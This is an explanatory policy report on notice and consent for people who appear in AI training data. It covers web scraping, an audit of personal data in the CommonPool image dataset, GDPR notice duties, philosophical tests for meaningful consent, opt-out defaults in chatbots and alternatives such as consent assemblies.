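# Consent and notice for people who appear in AI training data

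## People in training data and how they get there

Training data is the text, images and other records from which an AI model learns. Much of it comes from the web, where people write posts and reviews, appear in the background of photographs, and are named in news stories and other people's complaints. Most of them do not know that a developer has copied those pages, and hardly any were asked first. Giving notice means telling people what a developer does, or will do, with their data, and getting consent means getting their permission beforehand. An opt-out is a weaker arrangement in which the developer goes ahead unless the person refuses. The legal term for the person a piece of data is about is the data subject, whether or not that person wrote, uploaded or owned the data.

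Developers gather web pages by scraping, which means using programs called crawlers to visit pages and copy them automatically. Many start instead from the files of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of the same size, which drew on 33.9 million registered domains and included 668 million addresses new to the archive.

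A language model learns from its training data in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data. A training program runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts it to better predict each next token. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using smaller and more carefully chosen sets of worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that earn a reward when the model solves them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publicly documents every stage for one model family. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material and another 50 to 100 billion for handling long documents, all before post-training. A personal blog most likely enters a model during pretraining. Chatbot conversations are natural material for post-training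 because they show what users ask for.

### From upload to model

A graphic designer looking for work might post a résumé as an image on a slide-sharing site, with a phone number, a home address and the names of two referees. Someone might then pin the image to a collection on another site, and a search engine might keep a thumbnail. If Common Crawl's crawler visits these pages, it stores their code, including the image's URL and its alt-text, the short description that websites attach for readers who cannot see the picture.

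How images get from a web archive into a training dataset depends on who builds the dataset. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, traced the route for DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs released in April 2023. Its curators took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted the image addresses and alt-text, and managed to download 16.8 billion images. They filtered out sexual and toxic material, ran a program that marks faces, and removed images that also appear in standard tests. They then released a table that lists each image's address, text and some technical details but doesn't include the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a script that downloads every image from its original site.

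If the designer deletes the résumé from the slide site, later downloaders can't get it from there. But earlier downloaders still have the picture, the caption stays in the table, and the copies on other sites remain. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the links in their sample failed, although all of them had worked when the curators built the dataset. In about a fifth of those failures, the site's server denied access.

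Finally, a developer trains a model on the downloaded pairs. Training makes small changes to the model's parameters rather than storing the résumé as a document, and mostly leaves nothing that anyone could recognise. But Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers got the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near-copies of training pictures. Repeated items are a particular worry, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists removing duplicates as essential for keeping a model from memorising them.

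Organisations collect text in a similar way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes four steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026): the organisation sets criteria for what to collect, extracts the data, cleans it, and structures and stores the result. Cleaning can greatly shrink a collection. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates.

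Some developers also filter for personal information at this point. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model with a training set of 20.7 trillion tokens, mentions an expanded detector for identity markers in Common Crawl pages. Ettinger and colleagues filtered PDF files by asking whether each document was of a type that people mean to publish. Under this rule, they would remove a bank statement but keep a conference paper that lists its authors' employers. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs it examined. The rule is sensible for catching leaks, but because it depends on the document's purpose, it gives little protection to a person whom somebody else names in a document meant for publication.

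### The parties along the way

A news photograph shows the problem better than the résumé does. A photographer takes a picture of a street festival for a local newspaper, which puts it on its website. A passer-by's face is clearly visible at the edge. The table compares the photograph and the résumé using roles that Hong and colleagues distinguish.

| Party | Role | The résumé | The festival photograph |
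|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the data is about | The designer, and also the two referees | The passer-by |
| Uploader | Puts the item on the web | The designer, then whoever reposts it | The newspaper's picture editor |
| Rightholder | Owns the copyright | The designer | The photographer or the newspaper |
| Site host | Runs the website and sets its terms for crawlers | The slide-sharing site and the sites with copies | The newspaper |
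| Web archive | Copies pages in bulk | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Dataset curator | Selects, cleans and formats the data | The team behind CommonPool, for example | The same team |
| Developer | Trains a model on the dataset | An AI company or a university group | An AI company or a university group |

The designer fills several of these roles, but the passer-by fills only the one with the least direct control. A site host can block a crawler, a curator can delete a row, and a developer can choose not to use a dataset. The passer-by can only ask one of them to act, and must first learn that the picture exists. Asking does not always work. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same design, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website was responsible because the curators "are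 not hosting any of these images", which was true but did not help the patient.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, places duties mainly on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that a contractor who scrapes data on a developer's documented instructions may be only a processor, with the developer as controller. If a developer uses a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own processing. If the two plan the collection together, they may be jointly responsible. A person who wants the processing of their data stopped may therefore have to find and contact both the organisation that scraped it and every developer that used it.

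### Four situations that call for different treatment

Among people with no tie to the developer, those who wrote a public page themselves are in the best position, because they know the page exists and can edit it, take it down or sometimes attach a signal to it. The EDPB says that, as a rule of thumb, people who made data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. It also stresses that neither publishing a page nor leaving out a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go on a website, counts as consent to scraping. The campaign group Privacy International, in *Large language models and data protection* (2024), argues that before 2022 nobody would have expected their writing to be used this way. CommonPool draws entirely on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, so this applies to nearly everyone in it.

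People whom somebody else mentions or pictures may not know that the page exists, have no account on the site, and will probably never see a notice there. In CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. They think it plausible that parents agree to such pictures for a news article or blog, which is different from agreeing to their use in training a model. Résumés also contained information about other people, including referees' contact details, a father's name, and children's dates of birth. Developers have no existing relationship through which to reach these people, which any scheme for consent or notice must address.

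A platform can write to its users about AI training and give them a setting to refuse it. In much of the world, whether it does so is a business decision. Briceño (2025), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Meta trained on users' public posts, photos and comments, but not their private messages, and gave US users no way to decline. LinkedIn began using some US members' profiles and public posts in November 2025 and offered a setting to refuse. Meta also said it might use information about people without accounts, who have no settings page, when they appear in other people's public posts.

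Chatbot users supply data through conversations that feel private and can reveal more than anything they would post. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from six large US developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. They had to infer this for Amazon from a notice in the chat window because its written policies did not address it. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. Business customers' chats were typically excluded unless the customers opted in.

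Developers can most easily ask for consent in advance from chatbot users, because they can put the request on a screen they control. King and colleagues report that Anthropic trained on consumer chats only with the user's explicit agreement until September 2025, when it switched to an opt-out. But a user who describes their mother's illness to a chatbot cannot consent on her behalf.

### An audit of CommonPool

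Counting such people in a dataset is hard because nobody can look at billions of images, so Hong and colleagues worked from a sample. In April 2025 they downloaded the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs drawn at random, or 0.1% of the whole. They used software to read any text inside the images and flag possible names, card numbers and other identifiers. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging random strings of digits as account numbers, so the team checked flagged items by eye before counting them.

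The study found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates in CommonPool. It does not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset holds. In one case, the researchers traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so removing the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

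The team did estimate the number of résumés. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. The team then searched for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item agreed with the document on at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year. That left 168 documents. Scaling this up to the full dataset, with allowance for sampling error, gives between 136,000 and 200,000 images. The widely quoted "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range and covers only résumés that the team could tie to a real person. Scaling up all 805 in the same way would give around 800,000.

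CommonPool's download script blurs every face that the curators' detection program marked, unless the user turns blurring off. To see what the program had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random samples. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the curators' program had marked none. A manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them, and the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, 100 to 119 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would contain real faces and no blurring. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise from the picture alone. Still, 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 48 showed a young child. The count also leaves out pictures in which the program marked some faces but missed others, so it may miss bystanders in crowd scenes.

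These are also lower bounds because the text analysis covered only English and automatic tools miss personal details that do not follow a fixed pattern.

These findings offer some evidence about the datasets behind commercial models, though less than one might assume from the headline numbers. CommonPool comes from the same archive that many developers use, and its curators did more to protect privacy than the law required in many places. A company that scrapes data at this scale and filters it automatically should expect it to contain résumés and passports until it has checked. More directly, CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

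The audit does not establish a rate for any particular company. A developer may filter much better than CommonPool's curators did, or may add licensed archives and user uploads that contain more personal material. The figures are for captioned images, so they do not apply to plain-text datasets. Finding an item in a dataset also does not prove that a model can reproduce it.

An outsider could settle the question only by inspecting the data, which companies seldom allow. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year, gives them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data is among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly scored companies. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that disclosure about personal information and copyright was poor in 2023 and 2024,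 and that disclosure about training data did not improve in 2025.

### Why copyright and personal data are separate matters

A passer-by photographed at a festival and the newspaper that published the picture might both want it out of a training set, but they would rely on different rights. The newspaper would rely on copyright, which belongs to whoever made the work or later acquired it, and which the owner can license or sell. The passer-by would rely on data protection law, whose rights stay with the person pictured no matter who owns the photograph. If the newspaper licenses its archive to an AI developer, the developer has the copyright owner's permission but not the passer-by's, and the newspaper's agreement does not override any objection from the passer-by.

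Some training data involves either copyright or rights over personal data, but not both. A novel about invented characters has a copyright owner but describes no real person. A phone number on a club's contact page is personal data, but nobody holds copyright in it. A designer who writes a résumé has both kinds of rights in it, while the referees it lists have rights only over their personal data.

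The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats copyright objections and data subjects' rights separately in an example of a text-scraping project that would generally pass the board's test for going ahead without consent. The developer leaves out works whose rightholders have objected under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, but that alone would not be enough. It also makes it easier for data subjects to exercise their rights, limits what the model can memorise, and publishes its sources.

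Legal protection also varies by place. The GDPR covers personal data even when it is public. California's privacy law exempts much of the information people have made public themselves, if the business has a reasonable basis to believe they did so. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping can never meet that condition, because a crawler cannot determine who posted something or for whom. They cite no court that has adopted this legal argument. King and colleagues observed in 2025 that the strongest resistance to scraping in the United States had come through copyright suits. These suits can win money or deletion for authors and publishers, but they give no claim to people who merely appear in the material.

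Anyone who receives refusals has to distinguish rightholders from data subjects from the start, because they need different proof. A rightholder has to show ownership of a work, while a data subject has to show that the data is about them. A form that begins by asking for proof of ownership will turn away most of the people in the pictures.

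## What meaningful consent would require

Most of the theory of consent comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers need permission for things that would otherwise count as assault. Tom Beauchamp and Ruth Faden, bioethicists who helped develop the theory, distinguish two meanings of "informed consent" in *Informed Consent* (1995). In the first, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. In the second, informed consent is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A mature fifteen-year-old may understand and authorise an operation without having the legal power to approve it, while an adult may sign the form without understanding any of it.

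In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of US physicians said that informed consent involved the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think of it as explaining things to the patient. Website owners make the same mistake when they post a privacy policy and treat continued use of the site as agreement.

### Five tests

Beauchamp and Faden want institutions to measure their consent rules against real authorisation, while allowing for cost and efficiency. That benchmark leads to five tests for training data.

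| Test | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person knows that a developer has, or wants, data about them |
| Understanding | The person grasps in outline what the developer will do with the data and what could follow |
| Bearable cost | The person can refuse without much time or expense, and without losing something they reasonably depend on |
| Effect | A refusal changes what the developer does with the data |
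| Checking | The person, or someone independent acting for them, can find out whether it did |

Knowledge and understanding follow from the definition, since nobody can authorise a use they have never heard of or have badly misunderstood. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side was required to disclose. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), looks at what the person asking for consent has done. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian gets hurt taking a shortcut across the site. Unless the officials had publicised the danger, they cannot answer that the pedestrian chose to walk there. In the same way, someone who fails in a duty to inform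 cannot rely on a yes that results from that failure.

To consent meaningfully to the use of their data in training, people need to know the facts that would affect an ordinary person's decision: that the developer will copy the data, that a model might reproduce or imitate it, who will use the model, and whether they can withdraw consent later. They don't need a technical understanding of machine learning.

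Consent must be voluntary, which limits what people can be made to lose by refusing. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. Medical practice is stricter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, and treats even a threat of slight pain as invalidating consent. Developers seldom threaten anyone, but refusing may mean leaving a service. A designer who takes down a public résumé to keep it out of training sets may miss a job. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) cites US polls in which many people felt locked in to the services that collect their data. It is fair for someone who refuses to lose a feature that cannot work without the data, but not an unrelated one.

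A participant in medical research can withdraw at any point, unlike someone who has signed a contract to sell a car. The GDPR likewise lets people withdraw consent at any time. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) points out that this is hard to honour after training, because removing one person's influence from a model may require retraining it. If the developer plans to train again, a late refusal can still keep the data out of the next model, and in that case *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) goes too far in calling opting out after training pointless. To meet the effect test, a developer should at least tell people whether a refusal will affect the current model or only later ones.

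The checking test is needed more in AI training than in medical ethics, because a person who refuses training cannot see whether the developer complied, while a patient who refuses an injection can see that none is given. The best case for the test is the philosophical idea of non-domination, which holds that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. If only the developer knows whether it honoured a refusal, the person who refused still depends on its goodwill.

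A refusal needs to meet fewer of these tests than an agreement. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a patient's refusal usually binds the doctor even if the patient has misunderstood the facts, although consent based on the same misunderstanding would not be valid. The case for honoring a mistaken refusal is strongest when someone's body is at stake, but a person who mistakenly refuses to have their data used for training also loses very little, so a developer has no reason to override the refusal for that person's protection. Developers should accept a refusal without making people prove that they understand training or that it has harmed them.

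Some of these requirements are already law in some places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes India's data protection act as requiring that a notice make sense on its own and that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Using data covered by the act for a new purpose, such as model training, requires fresh consent unless an exception applies. Even if a developer follows all these rules, people may be unable to tell whether their data stayed out of a model.

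### Why notice and choice fails at scale

Online privacy usually relies on publishing a notice and letting people decide, an approach Solove (2013) calls privacy self-management in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. The law gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and Solove observes that their consent then legitimises nearly any use. But the harms build up over many small decisions, so people who judge each decision separately tend to miss them. Solove calls the problem a dilemma because the obvious remedy, having the state decide for people, takes away even more of their choice.

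In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take people to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at the assumed speed of 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. The number of sites is the weakest input, because they extrapolated it from weekly and monthly figures, but reading the policies of a third as many sites would still take 81 hours.

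A request about AI training could be much shorter than a privacy policy. If a developer asked five billion people for permission and each spent one minute on the request, the total would be about 83 million hours, or more than 40,000 years of full-time work. The burden on each person would still be small, since even a hundred such requests would take less than two hours. It would be harder to fit the necessary information into a minute. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed, a person can read 250 words in that time, a tenth of a typical policy, and those words have to cover what the developer collected, what it will do with it and how to refuse. Even a perfectly written request would not help people whom the developer cannot reach.

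In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while one that includes them will confuse even experts. They add that a company often cannot describe in advance how it will use data because it has not thought of the uses yet. US rules on medical research deal with this by allowing "broad consent" to future studies, which a 2018 post on the law blog Balkinization calls a way around informed consent. General-purpose models make the problem worse. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also produce political endorsements in the actor's voice.

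Pistilli and Trevelin's conclusion that informed consent becomes impossible in such cases seems too strong. An actor who knows that the uses are open-ended can still decide that the fee is worth the risk, much as some patients knowingly agree to treatments whose effects they cannot foresee. But the company has to tell the actor plainly that it cannot list the uses, and the actor cannot learn this from the phrase "audiobook narration."

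Consent also does little to limit what one person's data reveals about others. In an example from Barocas and Nissenbaum, analysts at the retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to a baby-shower registry, found the shopping habits that went with pregnancy, and then looked for the same habits in the records of customers who had not disclosed a pregnancy. Once the people who agree are nearly a representative sample, another person can hide almost nothing by refusing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority.

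In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave and to apply what they learn to anyone who shares the group's features. In the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen adds that even "gold standard consent" from one person lets a company profile others who resemble them. Individual rights cannot represent the interests of those other people, so Viljoen wants democratic institutions to govern data.

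Consent is not a reliable protection against profiling, because a model can infer things about one person from what it has learned from others. That is a weaker reason to give up on consent for training data as a whole. If someone keeps a passport scan or a hospital photograph out of a dataset, a model cannot reproduce it from that dataset, whatever it has learned about passports or hospitals from other people. Consent can protect a person against copying, quotation and imitation, but limits on profiling have to come from rules that apply to everyone.

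### Alternatives to asking everyone

Asking everyone for permission is difficult, and one common view is that people who publish something have already given it. Pistilli and Trevelin trace this idea to Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who argued in 1890 that a person's right to privacy in certain facts ends when that person publishes them. Their rule applies only to facts that the individual published. It has some appeal when someone posts a recipe, since that person cannot complain that strangers learn to cook from it. But it does not cover a passer-by in a newspaper's photograph or a referee on someone else's résumé.

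Even for authors, silence counts as consent only where a convention makes it so. A patient who holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe consents without speaking because both know what the gesture means. If Privacy International is right about what people expected before 2022, no such convention covered AI training then. The case for treating silence as consent is stronger when an author publishes today on a site whose owner clearly says that developers may train on it, provided the author has a working way to exclude the page.

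Another defence is that a model learns general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a résumé, which wrongs nobody. Medical ethics partly supports this. US rules let review boards waive consent for some minimal-risk research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that individual consent may add little protection in studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could assess.

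Scraped web data, however, is not anonymised, and usually no review board has looked at the project. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorised. A model can also learn patterns that belong to one person, such as a voice or an illustrator's style, and can then compete with that person without copying any recording or picture. The defence is therefore best suited to pages that add only to a model's general command of language. Those may well be the majority, but a developer that relies on this defence needs evidence that its model did not memorise the rest.

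Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a new use of information is wrong if it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover who may pass on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. King and Meinhardt similarly note that a person may be happy to share their live location with a friend, but not to have an advertiser collect it without asking. By the same reasoning, using the hospital photograph in CommonPool for training breaks the terms on which parents would have shared it, whether or not anyone posted a notice. A developer or regulator can use this reasoning to rule out whole categories of data without contacting anybody.

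AI training is too new to have settled norms. If norms simply follow practice, developers who scrape for long enough will create a norm that permits it. Nissenbaum instead asks whether the new use serves the purposes and values of the setting as well as the old norm did. People will disagree about that, and those in the minority still have no way to keep their own data out. Contextual integrity works well for identifying data that nobody should take without asking, but it does not replace a right to refuse.

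*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the decision to consent assemblies, which are randomly selected groups with roughly the same make-up as the people affected. Members would hear from the developer and others, discuss the proposal, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. This could work for bystanders and for data collected years ago, where individual requests are impractical. The paper sets out a design but does not test it. Its precedents are citizens' assemblies such as those in Ireland on abortion and same-sex marriage. It also cites a study in which participants reached agreement in 97.5% of the privacy scenarios they negotiated, in just over three minutes on average. Such small negotiations are weak evidence for how an assembly would handle a dataset that covers most of the web, and it is unclear who would have the authority to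 convene one.

One can also object in principle that an assembly cannot authorise something on behalf of a person who never agreed to be bound by it. Supporters can answer that people accept governments changing traffic rules without asking each driver. But traffic rules would stop working if drivers could opt out, whereas a training set still works without one person's page. So an assembly could reasonably set the default and the conditions, as long as individuals can still refuse.

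The last alternative is to give up on consent and offer people an effective right to refuse. Some countries do this with organ donation, taking organs from the dead unless they had objected. Supporters often say that silence is presumed consent if opting out is easy, and critics call that a fiction. A more candid defence is that the policy does without consent but is justified by the large benefit to recipients and the small harm to the dead. A developer could make the same kind of case for training data, and the GDPR's legitimate-interest ground has a similar structure.

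People who have never heard of a dataset cannot refuse to be in it, so a developer cannot infer anything from their silence. That is one reason to favour opt-in as the default, as King and Meinhardt do. Solove has since moved towards a middle position. *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes his argument that, because most privacy consent is fictitious, it should give companies less legitimacy and come with duties that they owe regardless of consent.

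What a developer should do probably depends on whether it can reach the person. It can reach its own chatbot users, so it can ask them first, and the difficulty of contacting billions of strangers does not excuse it from doing so. When it cannot reach people, the most it can offer is a right to refuse. It should then publicise that right widely, make refusing easy, act on refusals and let outsiders check that it does. It should not describe people who stayed silent as having consented, and it still has to protect them, for example by filtering out their personal details.

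### Legitimacy and alignment

An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that acts in line with people's intentions, preferences or values. One argument for consent is that a model trained over people's objections cannot legitimately count as aligned with them, however well it treats them. On this argument, calling a model aligned with a group means claiming that its priorities are in some sense the group's own. Whether that claim holds depends on how the developer arrived at the priorities, as well as on whether the group likes the results. People who objected to the use of their words rejected that process, so the developer cannot claim that they authorized the resulting priorities.

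The part about procedure has good support. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates how well a system meets its objectives from whether whoever set them had the right to. It argues that treating a well-aligned system as automatically legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it gathered views from the right people and counted them properly. It has output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. A wise ruler whom nobody chose could have output legitimacy but not input legitimacy.

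The link between training data and a model's priorities is weak. Most pretraining text does not describe what its author wants from an AI system. A page on bicycle repair, for example, teaches a model about bicycles, and developers set many of the model's priorities later, in post-training. Training on people's writing without their consent may still wrong them, just as a historian who quotes from a diary against the family's wishes may wrong the family without claiming to speak for them.

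The argument is stronger when a developer treats data as evidence of what people value, for example by training on users' ratings of answers or by saying that a model reflects humanity because it learned from people's writing. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), a system trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that procedure, and the phrase "human values" hides how much people disagree. A developer has even less basis for claiming to represent people who refused to take part.

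People who object to scraping never agreed to a procedure for deciding what developers may scrape. A defender of scraping might compare them to voters who lost an election, but *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that a voter can disagree with a result and still have agreed beforehand to majority rule.

If a developer honours every objection, it no longer uses anyone's words against their will, but its model learns only from people who were willing. This can weaken input legitimacy, which depends on hearing from the right people. People who refuse would need another way to be heard that does not involve training on their writing, such as a survey or a place on an assembly.

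The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it began with. A developer cannot present people's data as a sign of their endorsement if those people refused to provide it, but this implies nothing about how the model behaves. If two developers ended up with models that had identical parameters, and one had everyone's permission while the other ignored thousands of objections, no test of the models' behaviour could distinguish them.

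Whether refusals change a model's behaviour is a separate, empirical question that depends on who refuses and how much data is removed with them. Whether a model is easier to audit depends on the records its developer keeps. A developer could keep no list of what it used even if it asked everyone for permission, and it could document each file while ignoring every objection.

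## Notifying people and asking for permission

A developer can notify people directly, by sending them a message or showing them a question on screen. It can also change its terms and privacy policy, or publish a description of its training data. Direct messages can tell people the most, but they reach only people the developer knows how to contact. Anyone can read a public description, though few people will come across it.

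In the EU, what a developer must tell people, and when, depends on where it got their data. Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that a controller collects from the person the data is about, and Article 14 covers data from anywhere else, including scraped websites. In both cases the controller must explain who it is, why it is using the data, on what legal ground, and what rights the person has. Under Article 14 it must also state what kinds of data it holds and where they came from. The controller must provide Article 13 information when it collects the data, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), while Article 14 normally allows up to a month. If the legal ground is legitimate interest, the controller must also name the interest, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026).

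Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR can both apply to a single conversation. When someone asks a chatbot about their mother's illness, Article 13 covers the data they supply about themselves and Article 14 covers the data about their mother. A notice on the screen reaches only the person typing, so it does not inform the mother.

### Asking chatbot users

A dialog box in a chatbot app can tell people how their data may be used for training and ask for their permission at the same time. It can reach everyone who opens the app with a personal account, and they can answer before they type anything. People who use a chatbot through work usually don't get this choice, because their employer's contract determines whether their data is used.

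The main providers mostly do not ask users for permission before training on their content. OpenAI tells users in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that they can opt out of having their content used for training, which means that training is on until they do. Anthropic's policy has the same default. ConductAtlas, in *Anthropic · Anthropic Privacy Policy*, quotes it as covering users' inputs and outputs "unless users opt out". King and colleagues found the same apparent default at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the digital rights group EFF describes default collection as common among AI tools.

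Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so leaving a training setting switched on does not count. A company that trains on people's data by default in the EU therefore needs another legal ground, usually legitimate interest. In the United States, it may not have to offer the setting at all. Jessani notes in *AI and consumer rights* that more than 20 states have comprehensive privacy laws, but that these generally give people no broad right to opt out of AI training.

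The design of the dialogue also matters. When online platforms let users choose between a feed based on profiling and one that is not, the EDPB expects them to present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and honour the choice. They should also stop collecting data for profiling while the other option is active. These rules were written for recommender systems, but they would also suit a request to train on chats. A large "Accept" button above a small switch that is already on would present the options unequally and nudge people towards agreeing. A company that kept storing a user's chats for training after a refusal, in case the user later changed their mind, would break the rule on stopping collection.

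### What an unchanged setting shows

Users' settings and their poll answers are both imperfect measures of whether they mind AI training on their data. A company might cite the many users who leave training switched on as evidence that they do not mind, but if the same users tell a pollster that they do, at least one of the measures is misleading.

A user may leave the setting alone because they agree with it, never saw it, meant to change it later, or doubt that changing it would do anything. The company's records look the same in every case. A survey has the opposite problem, because it raises a subject the person may not have been thinking about and lets them object without giving anything up. The wording can also push the answer either way. "Should companies need your permission to train on your private conversations?" and "Would you share your chats to help improve a free service?" both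 invite a yes, although the first yes favors restricting the use of chats and the second favors allowing it.

A company could separate these explanations with an experiment. It would require a random group of users to answer the question with no option preselected, and compare their choices with those of users who have the usual default. Suppose 5% of the default group switch training off, while 50% of the other group refuse. Then 45 of every 100 users would refuse if asked directly but count as agreeing under the default. The experiment would measure what people choose when they have to, which neither the default nor a poll does, but it would not show whether they understood the question. Until a company publishes such figures, the share of users who leave the setting unchanged is weak evidence of what users want.

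### Changed terms and privacy policies

When a company starts training on data it already holds, it often announces the change in an email or a banner that links to new terms. This reaches people with accounts, including those who rarely log in. If the company says only that its terms have changed, they learn almost nothing unless they follow the link. They can then look for an opt-out setting, close the account or keep using the service. Continued use does not show that they approve, because they may feel unable to leave.

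Privacy policies can reach people without accounts, but only if those people think to look for them. OpenAI's policy for Europe links to a separate help-centre article about training. Anthropic has a separate notice on how it trains its models, which also covers people who are not registered users and describes their privacy rights. Another Anthropic article explains how to make a request about personal data in its training material, such as data from public websites. A passer-by in a newspaper photograph who found Anthropic's pages would learn that the company trains on public web data and how to make a request, but not whether the photograph is in the training data.

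Regulators can also require a company to inform the public. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes how Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT in March 2023. A month later, the regulator accepted OpenAI's remedies, which included a privacy notice for both users and non-users and a way for anyone in Europe to opt out of training. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in print and online. OpenAI said it would appeal. A campaign like this could reach people who have never visited an AI company's website and tell them how to object, but it could not tell them whether their data had been used.

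### When a developer may skip individual notice

Article 14 of the GDPR exempts cases where telling each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers who scrape the web depend on this exemption.

The EDPB addressed the exemption in its draft guidelines on web scraping, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened to public comment until 30 October. It accepts that a developer might not have to inform people individually, depending on how the developer designs the processing. The law firm Sidley reports in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) that the developer must justify the exemption case by case, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. Another firm, Slaughter and May, adds that the developer must therefore assess each dataset separately.

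Sidley summarises two examples from the board. In the first, a developer collects data on thousands or millions of people from many sources over 20 years, has published a privacy notice, and has excluded data that directly identifies anyone. Notifying each person would probably take disproportionate effort. In the second, a developer targets a closed group of 5,000 identifiable people, with data spanning two years, and would probably have to notify them.

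Real web datasets can combine features of both examples. CommonPool has the scale of the first, but its résumés contain names, phone numbers and email addresses. Although sending 200,000 emails costs little, the developer would first have to search the dataset for people and build a list of their contact details, which creates a new privacy risk. Many addresses would be out of date, and many recipients would reasonably take the message for a scam. A developer that can find contact details reliably enough to email people can also delete the documents that contain them, which protects people better. A developer that neither emails people nor deletes the documents has a weak claim to the exemption, because the board's favourable example assumes that identifying data has been removed.

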